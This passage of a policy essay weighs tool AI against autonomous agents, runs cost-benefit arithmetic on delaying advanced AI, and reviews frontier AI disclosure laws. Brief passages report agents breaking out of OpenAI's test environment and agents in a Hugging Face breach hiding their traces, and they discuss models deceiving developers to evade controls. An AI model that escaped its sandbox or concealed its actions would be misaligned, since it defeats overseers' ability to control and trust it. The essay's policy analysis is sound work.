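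### What makes a system a tool

Aguirre sets out his proposal in *A Better Path for AI*, a series of essays from May 2026. The institute introduced the series in its newsletter that month, *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, as a follow-up to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and an earlier essay by Aguirre. Donline (2026), a blogger who signed the declaration, lists the proposal's main parts: rules that tie legal responsibility to a system's autonomy, oversight that increases with capability and risk, controls on computing power, and a description of tool AI that could compete commercially. Aguirre argued on the institute's podcast, in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control and against racing to automate people's work or build superintelligence.

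He sorts AI systems by three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without someone directing each step. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in this sense but has little autonomy or generality. A chatbot that only answers questions is general and fairly intelligent but acts only when a user prompts it. A self-driving car is autonomous and drives well but can't do other tasks.

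Aguirre uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a system that is strong in all three. The Future of Life Institute argues that such a system is by nature a replacement for people, and points out that OpenAI itself defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do most paid work better than people can.

The restrictions therefore depend on the combination of properties. In a paper for the AI Action Summit in Paris, the Future of Life Institute (2025) proposed no requirements for AI that is weak in all three, and progressively more for systems strong in one, two or three. It defended these tiers by arguing that regulators should not test nuclear reactors in the same category as sandwiches. Under a similar scheme in Aguirre's earlier essay, developers would have to register a model strong in two properties before training it and pass independent audits before releasing it.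 A model strong in all three would need official approval before training. He would prohibit models above a set amount of computing power until governments agreed to lift the limit.

In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre says that AI tools can greatly speed up other technologies even if nobody builds AGI. He argues that nuclear physics can advance without an AI physicist because there are already human physicists. He would give them, along with biologists and chemists, more powerful tools. For jobs that need a broad range of abilities, he suggests connecting several components with ordinary software. Some components might be opaque, but none would be close to AGI, and people could follow what passed between them.

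His scheme easily separates AlphaFold from a fully autonomous researcher. A general model is harder to classify because it is strong in two properties while it answers a doctor's question and in all three once someone connects it to a computer and leaves it to work overnight. Aguirre told TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI* that current systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something", but AI companies have since supplemented those systems with agents.

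### Evidence from screening and storms

The strongest medical evidence for AI tools comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, software scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk scans while two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas.

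Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers that were found at screening or emerged before the next one, compared with 73.8% without AI, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, the software had reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers that emerged between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers did not measure whether fewer women died, which would take many more years of follow-up.

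This mammography software is tool AI because it does one job and a radiologist makes the decision. It also fits Javorsky's account of when AI works, because hospitals have large collections of mammograms with records of which women turned out to have cancer.

Weather forecasting has even better data, and forecasters learn within days whether a prediction was right. Google DeepMind published its hurricane model in Nature in August 2026. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which could give people in a storm's path about an extra day's warning (AFP, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compared it with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September.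 The model was better at predicting storms' paths, by up to 30% at five days, and about as good at predicting their strength.

Forecasters at the center still decide what to tell the public. This benefit did not require a general system, and autonomy seems unlikely to add much to it.

### Evidence from general models

General-purpose models have also begun to do scientific work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task for which scientists usually use specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding to all five targets OpenAI chose. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature.

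That result counts against the view that general models are useful only for conversation. But specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the result came from a general model combined with bounded tools. This combination resembles the composite systems Aguirre recommends, except that its general model was close to the most capable available. A protein that binds to its target in a laboratory also still has to go through everything that Javorsky says slows drug development.

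Anthropic's enzyme discovery is harder to fit into Aguirre's scheme. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. Having so many general models work for that long with little direction is close to the combination Aguirre wants to restrict.

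Credit for the result is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them.

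If Mestre is right, human scientists had already reached the same result, and the agents showed speed more than a new ability. Autonomous general models can make discoveries that nobody directed them to look for if Anthropic's account is right. Either way, patients have not benefited yet, and as of early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

The optimists' case for using AI against cancer mostly describes work that specialised tools could do. *Must AI cure cancer?*, an article from the newsletter Faster, Please!, bases the case on speed, scale and precision. AI could find patterns in genetic data and scans, match patients to treatments and screen billions of molecules. None of these tasks requires a system that sets its own goals. But Javorsky's argument against superintelligence in biology doesn't extend to every science. She agreed in her podcast interview that AI could massively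 accelerate mathematics and physics, where the rules are known, and general models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

### Energy

Campaigners who promise clean energy from AI usually mean fusion, along with better grids and new materials. In a fusion reactor, magnets must hold a gas hotter than the Sun's core away from the walls, and the gas can become unstable within a fraction of a second. Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network in a simulator and then used it to control the magnets of an experimental reactor in Switzerland. The network held the gas in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once. Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used a similar method at a reactor in San Diego to predict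 and avoid a common instability.

Each controller does only one task, and does it autonomously because no person could act as fast. No fusion plant sells power yet. The controllers solve part of the problem, but engineers still have to find materials that survive inside a reactor and build a reactor that produces more electricity than it uses.

Progress on materials is less certain. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that an AI model had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 looked stable enough to be worth making. Such materials could improve batteries and solar panels. Critics who examined the list found that some of the crystals were unworkable, and that few were both new and obviously useful. Predictions like these give chemists a place to start, but they still have to make and test the materials.

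AI applications that already exist could bring less dramatic energy gains sooner. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that sensors and AI-based management could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines. It also estimated that better control of heating, cooling and other equipment in buildings could save about 300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year worldwide.

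AI also uses a lot of electricity. The agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. The savings from buildings, if fully achieved, would cover a little over half of that increase. The comparison looks better for carbon emissions. The agency estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or about 5% of energy-related emissions, and expected data centres to cause about 300 million tonnes that year.

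The savings are less certain than the growth in data centres. Companies are already building the data centres, and have raised their spending since the agency made its projection in April 2025. The savings depend on millions of building owners, factories and grid operators adopting the software, and the agency warned that nothing then under way would ensure this. Javorsky's point about cancer could also apply to energy, because what is missing is mostly data, skills, regulation and financial incentives.

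Advocates of tool AI could also point out that optimising a building takes a small model and little computing power, while training and running large general models is a main reason that data centres' electricity demand is growing so fast. But the agency's totals do not separate small models from large ones, and they also include ordinary services such as video and email.

### Do tools turn into agents?

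Even if tools can deliver the benefits, companies may also build AI that acts on its own. Holden Karnofsky, then of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He suggested that a very capable AI could work like Google Maps, calculating and displaying the best route while the driver chooses whether to take it. He thought an AI that only gives advice would avoid many of the dangers of one that acts.

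The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such a division would not last, partly for commercial reasons. He argued that requiring a person to approve each step slows the system down, so a firm that lets its AI act without approval will outcompete one that doesn't. This matters most where speed is important, as in trading or computer security.

The other part is technical. Branwen argued that a system learns better when it can choose its own actions, such as which data to collect, which experiment to run next or how long to keep thinking about a problem. If so, even someone who only wants accurate answers has a reason to build an agent, because it would give better ones.

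The past few years have mostly supported his view. AI companies began with chatbots and now sell agents that write software for hours without supervision. A developer can turn a chatbot into an agent with a simple program that repeatedly runs the model's commands, shows it the results and prompts it for the next step. So a regulator who allows a powerful general model as a tool has also allowed most of what a developer needs to build an agent.

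In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that many separate AI services, each doing a limited task and then stopping, could together do whatever a single general agent could, including scientific research. Nobody would need to combine them into one system with goals of its own. Firms might do so anyway, because handing work from one service to the next takes time and loses information.

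In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would build theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals and take no actions. If it worked, it would have the generality and intelligence that drug discovery may need, without autonomy. A user could still ask it which action would best achieve some aim and connect its answers to a machine that carries them out, so the design protects better against a system with its own aims than against people who want an agent.

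Aguirre accepts that agents have a commercial advantage today and wants the law to remove it. If a company were fully liable for whatever a highly autonomous general system did, it might find it cheaper to sell a tool that keeps a person in charge. This could work for harms that a court can trace and a company can pay for. Liability is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed what the company could pay, and it does not bind developers in countries without such a law.

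Javorsky's account of medicine suggests that Branwen's commercial argument also has limits. When a trial lasts six years, a company gains almost nothing by saving the hour a scientist spends checking an AI's proposal. The pressure to remove people is greatest in work that is done entirely on a computer and gives immediate results, such as programming, mathematics and searching databases. Programming includes building better AI, so a government could succeed in limiting medicine to AI tools and still face the same race in AI research.

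### Benefits shown and benefits promised

Bounded AI tools have already detected breast cancer earlier, improved hurricane forecasts, produced a vast catalogue of protein structures and controlled experimental fusion reactors. The evidence is strongest for screening and forecasting, because researchers compared those tools with existing practice on real patients and storms.

Far fewer scientific benefits have come only from general models. The clearest example is solving open problems in mathematics. Anthropic's enzyme search may be another, depending on how much people guided it and what the enzymes turn out to do. Protein design is not an example, because specialised models were already doing it and helped GPT-6 do it.

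AI has not yet delivered the promised cure for cancer, century of biological progress in a decade, or cheap fusion power. Most of the energy that AI could save is not being saved yet either, although the software exists. Whether a promise becomes a benefit does not always depend on how capable the AI is. For example, a bounded model identified halicin, a potential antibiotic, among thousands of known compounds, but at least six years later doctors still cannot prescribe it.

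## What does delay cost, and how much risk would justify it?

Andreessen is right that if advanced AI would save people whom bounded tools cannot, some of them will die during any delay. But a delay may also lower the chance that AI kills everyone, so the useful question is how much a year's delay would have to lower that chance to justify those deaths.

### A break-even sum

About 63.6 million people will die in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026). The world's population is about 8.3 billion, according to *All countries*, a table from INED, the French institute for population studies. Both sources use the latest United Nations projections. Roughly 0.77% of the world's population therefore dies each year.

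Suppose advanced AI would prevent a fraction *f* of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 63.6 million × *f* lives. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people, so lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 83 million lives on average. The delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by:

63.6 million × *f* ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.77 × *f* percentage points

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, about 32 million more people would die if it were delayed by a year. To justify that, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.38 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.62%. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, about 6.4 million more people would die, and a reduction of 0.077 points, or 1 in 1,300, would be enough. The delay has to remove this risk and not just postpone it. If nobody learns how to make AI safer during the year, just as many people die and the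 risk is no lower.

Even the first year of delay matters, although new treatments would take years to reach patients, because delaying the AI by a year pushes the whole schedule back by a year. So *f* should describe AI's effect once the treatments are in wide use, leaving out any deaths that existing tools would prevent in the meantime.

This calculation counts all deaths equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a cure might give them ten more years, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. On those figures, the break-even reduction for *f* = 0.5 falls from 0.38 points to about 0.1. If AI could reverse ageing, however, an 80-year-old would have as much to gain as a child, and the break-even reduction would return to 0.38 points.

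The calculation also leaves out harms other than death. Delay would prolong illness and poverty that AI might have relieved, and rushing could lead to a permanent dictatorship that left everyone alive. The largest omission is future people, who will never exist if humanity dies out.

### Counting future people

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost when technological progress is delayed, if everyone who might ever live counts equally. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and that each could support about 10 billion people. On those assumptions, every second's delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives.

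Despite this apparently overwhelming case for speed, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should take priority. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, he concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

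Bostrom's result depends on counting the creation of happy people as a benefit, adding up their welfare more or less without limit, and discounting the distant future little or not at all. He saw that the answer changes without the first assumption. Someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

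Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is wary of such enormous numbers. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he points out that on some estimates of the future population, a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation amounts to trillions of expected deaths. Crossing a street may be more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, so nobody could live by such a calculation. He sympathises with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, but calls it "an impractical detour" when AI may threaten people alive now.

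Even someone who gives moral weight to future people should not delay superintelligence forever, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity in the meantime, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented it. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs this ongoing risk against the one-off risk of launching. In his model, humanity should wait as long as each year of delay raises the chance of a safe launch by more than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk were 0.1% a year, a year's delay would have to raise the chance of a safe launch by about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

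### Wealth, long life and extinction

Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for the prosperity AI might bring. He gave his answer in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper whose final version appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

In the simpler of Jones's two models, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says the risk figures are "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

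As people get richer, further growth adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose by dying. Jones measures this with the ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption. For the average American, that is about $250,000 to $40,000, or about 6. Society should keep the AI running until this ratio reaches the yearly growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10.

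How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When the coefficient of risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. When the coefficient is 2, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

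The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If the AI carries a 2% yearly risk instead of 1%, the target ratio drops to 5. Americans are already above that, so they should never switch the AI on.

In the second model, society makes a single decision to adopt AI or do without it, and faces the whole danger at once. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction it should accept:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
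|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

A risk-averse society would accept only a small risk of extinction in exchange for even infinite wealth, but it would accept a large one for longer lives. Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are in the same units, because both concern the chance of being alive. He assumes that 1% of people die each year and discounts the future by 1% a year, so a life is worth 1 ÷ (1% + 1%), or 50 discounted years. Halving mortality makes it worth 1 ÷ (1% + 0.5%), or about 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so people would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for longer lives, even with no gain in wealth.

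The more years of life AI could add, the more risk it would be rational to accept to get them. This is awkward for campaigners who promise great medical benefits while arguing for safeguards.

In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight increases. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. This second result can be reconciled with *Astronomical Waste* because Jones compares AI now with no AI ever, while Bostrom compares AI now with AI later. A risk worth taking when the alternative is never having AI may not be worth taking to get AI ten years sooner.

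Jones says he leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds that possibility, along with 2% yearly growth when the AI is not running. That growth makes the gamble less attractive. In one case it cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and in another it makes it best never to run the AI.

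Houlden then tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only when risk aversion is low and either the pause achieves the larger reduction or society discounts the future lightly. At best, it adds 3.27% to the value of the future. In the other cases, the lost growth outweighs the added safety. A very risk-averse society would run the AI only briefly anyway, so it has less to gain from making it safer. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but reported in August 2025 that an error in the code had hidden some cases in which pausing was best.

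Society can also reduce the risk by spending money rather than delaying AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reasons that if people value their lives at about $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each of them. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of national income a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% is justified even if future generations are given no weight. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its national income to limit deaths from Covid, according to a figure from Jones that the economist Joshua Gans cites in *I think we will be ok*.

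Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but notes that Jones does not specify who would do the spending. A government that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people in other countries, so each government has a reason to leave the spending to others.

### Bostrom's case for launching sooner

Bostrom (2026) returns to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time counting only people alive today. The paper compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The surgery could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill them before long.

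He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now alive have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

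The 97% limit on acceptable risk applies when the only alternative is a permanent ban, and it assumes superintelligence would cure ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom does not recommend launching at 97%, because waiting might lower the risk.

His main model is about how long to wait. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying at a constant rate. The best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to:

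(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which risk declines. As in the break-even calculation, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of extinction by more than it raises the risk of ordinary death.

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% because a constant death rate of one in 40 gives an average of 40 years to live. But people do not die at a constant rate. Deaths are concentrated in old age, and only 0.77% of the population dies in a year. His assumption gives the right life expectancy but more than three times too many deaths in the early years, when he is deciding whether to wait. The difference matters a great deal if the risk at the start is 20%:

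| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay with 2.5% yearly mortality | Best delay with 0.77% yearly mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The true figures would be somewhat lower than those in the last column, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, with steady but unspectacular safety research, a realistic death rate lengthens the delay from months to many years. Both columns also show, as Bostrom emphasises, that waiting is pointless if research progresses very slowly and that a short wait is enough if it progresses very fast.

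In Bostrom's model, adding a 3% annual discount on the future favours later launches, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries people stand to gain. Assuming that life after a launch would be twice as good favours earlier ones. Bostrom also allows for people valuing each extra year less the more years they already have, which makes them more cautious. His version of this assumption is mild, and would lower the 97% limit only to about 93%.

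He then divides the wait into the time before anyone can build such a system and the time between building it and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it directly and use it to help them. A pause is most valuable then, typically for some months or a few years, and its length should be adjusted according to the results of safety tests. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That advice depends on developers being able to contain the finished system while they study it, but agents that were presumably much less capable than a superintelligence broke out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026.

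His answer would also change if medical research were about to slow ageing dramatically without superintelligence. He says people might then reasonably wait 50 years for a safer launch, because most of them would live to see it.

Häggström replied in *Full speed ahead!*, an essay that also criticises Amodei. He objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, whom many living people care about, and measures well-being without asking what people prefer. He writes that an average person would probably reject even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey to support this, but it is a fair challenge to a model in which people would risk almost everything for a very long life.

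Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection. In a foreword to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set aside the analysis that counts future people and that it "might never get done". When a reader questioned his focus on existing people, Bostrom replied that he would not argue it was the correct view or the one he would endorse overall. Häggström finds this evasive and thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which half of the analysis to publish.

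Bostrom and Jones also both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. By that logic, killing up to 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would be acceptable under Bostrom's first model. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two cases differently and that this could justify more caution.

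### Hendrycks against utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety worries about who will make these calculations. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians have too much influence at AI companies. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, no matter whose it is. If AI systems can be happy and can be copied in vast numbers, a universe full of contented AIs might contain far more well-being than one reserved for humans. A utilitarian might accept a risk of human extinction to create that universe.

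He imagines that voters decide to keep humans in charge of society. Utilitarian employees who believed AIs would govern better might still release systems able to take control. He calls this an "insider threat" and thinks the US government may eventually need to block it. As an alternative, he proposes Eigenism, a theory in which people care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected.

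Hendrycks's evidence is mainly that senior staff have personal and professional ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. He also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better than people. Neither the ties nor the estimate shows that anyone plans to act this way, and Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

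In the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one reader responded that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs may turn out to have no feelings or to suffer. The same reader objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, even though slave owners would have disliked them too. Another reader noted that an AI with the wrong goals would not maximise anyone's well-being, so a utilitarian has every reason to insist on safety first.

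The best answer to Hendrycks combines these points with Bostrom's two papers. Bostrom concluded that safety could justify millions of years of delay when he gave impartial weight to everyone who might live, and he argued for an early launch when he left future people out. Eigenism would also give distant generations little weight, which would remove one of the strongest reasons for delay.

But this answers only part of the objection. *Astronomical Waste* defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically limits its potential. If happy AIs replaced humanity and settled the galaxies, that might not count as a catastrophe. A utilitarian who was sure the AIs would be happy would have much less reason to protect humans, which is the case Hendrycks fears. Most people would want human survival to count for more than it does in this view.

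### Who may accept the risk?

A company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, unlike a patient who chooses surgery and risks only their own. Häggström's 2025 paper opens with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two family members. Häggström says any sane passenger would refuse, but that the driver did at least ask for consent.

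Medical ethics requires informed consent, but Häggström doubts that the rule can apply to a whole planet. Giving each person a veto would block every large project, but without vetoes some people would face the risk without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and says that the least he would accept is consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

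No existing institution could hold such a vote, and a national election would include only a small share of the people at risk. Even a global majority would be accepting danger on behalf of the minority, children and people not yet born.

Consent is also a problem for those who want to wait. A dying patient has not agreed to give up a possible cure for the sake of other people's safety. Campaigners can answer that failing to rescue someone is different from putting them in danger. Most people accept this distinction, and it is a reason to require more justification for launching than for waiting. But the patient's loss still counts against delay, particularly if a government forbids the research that would have produced the cure.

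People's differing interests would divide any vote on delay. Bostrom thinks that those who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones similarly argues that the poorest people gain most from growth and may accept risks that comfortable people would refuse. The campaigns for safeguards come mostly from rich countries, where the average person loses less from delay.

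Another difficulty is that companies take the risk one model at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, a personal limit he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them, so any agreement would have to cover their combined risk.

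### Why people who accept the arithmetic still disagree

The uncertain inputs matter far more than the known ones. Demographers can count deaths to within a few per cent, but nobody can measure the chance that AI will cause extinction, or how much a year of safety research would reduce it.

If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 would lead to about 3.2 million deaths that AI would have prevented. To offset those deaths, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily believe that it would, since that is only 1/260 of the risk. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would have to believe that the pause removes more than a third of the risk, which is harder to believe. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the second person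 could not support the pause, because it would have to remove more risk than they think exists.

They could also agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about the pause. One may expect researchers to use the time well, while the other expects rival developers to catch up, so that the pause gains nothing or makes matters worse. Which of them is right depends on whether governments could enforce the pause.

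People's moral views matter most when the likely reduction in risk is small. Someone who counts future generations will usually accept a long delay for a slight gain in safety, while someone who counts only people now alive has to weigh that gain against the known number of deaths during the delay. When the expected reduction is large, the two can agree. If a year's work would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, the delay is worth it even for people now alive and even if AI would prevent every death, because the one-point reduction is larger than the 0.77% of people who would die that year.

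## Which safeguards would let AI development continue under supervision?

A government can supervise frontier AI without halting it. It can require companies to disclose how they test their models, submit to outside audits, or get approval before releasing a model. By December 2026, California and the European Union had disclosure rules in force, while federal proposals for compulsory audits and release approval were still before the US Congress.

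### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a rough proxy for how capable the model will be. A company with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it annually. In the framework, the company explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, which results would make it add protections, and how it prevents theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, usually every three months. Smaller companies covered by the law only have to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

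The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far lower than human extinction, so a legislator who doubts the extinction arguments can still support the law. New York has since passed a similar law, The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 2027, according to an opinion article on Fox News. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, SB 315.

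The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the Act's stricter duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and that the European Commission can extend them to a model below that threshold because of its capabilities. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which California's regulators cannot do under SB 53.

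| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or by designation |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
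| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, a company must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have injured nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents in that breach tried to hide their traces, so the breach might have qualified, but a company's lawyers could dispute every part of that test.

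The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would make any loss of control reportable. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, this covers any model that breaks out of its sandbox. Under Anthropic's legislative proposal, a loss of control would still be reportable only if someone were hurt.

Companies write these reports themselves, so regulators also depend on employees to expose a false or missing one. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who warn of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft from June 2026 that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have protected all employees and contractors. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with double back pay, damages and legal costs, according to the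 *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the draft protected only people who reported a violation of federal AI law, so it would have been little help to an engineer who saw a danger that no law forbade. The published summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no whistleblower section.

The main weakness of disclosure laws is that each company decides what its framework contains. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Carson's lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the state laws necessary but objects that they do not guarantee an adequate framework. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), defends mandatory disclosure as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

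### The September letter to the Senate

Senators were already negotiating stronger measures when the 20 organisations wrote to them on 16 September 2026. Two days earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had reported on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

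The letter's signatories demand that the government set binding safety standards itself, so that companies cannot write their own. They want compulsory independent evaluations of advanced models, both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one. They also want federal law to set a floor, leaving states free to add stricter rules.

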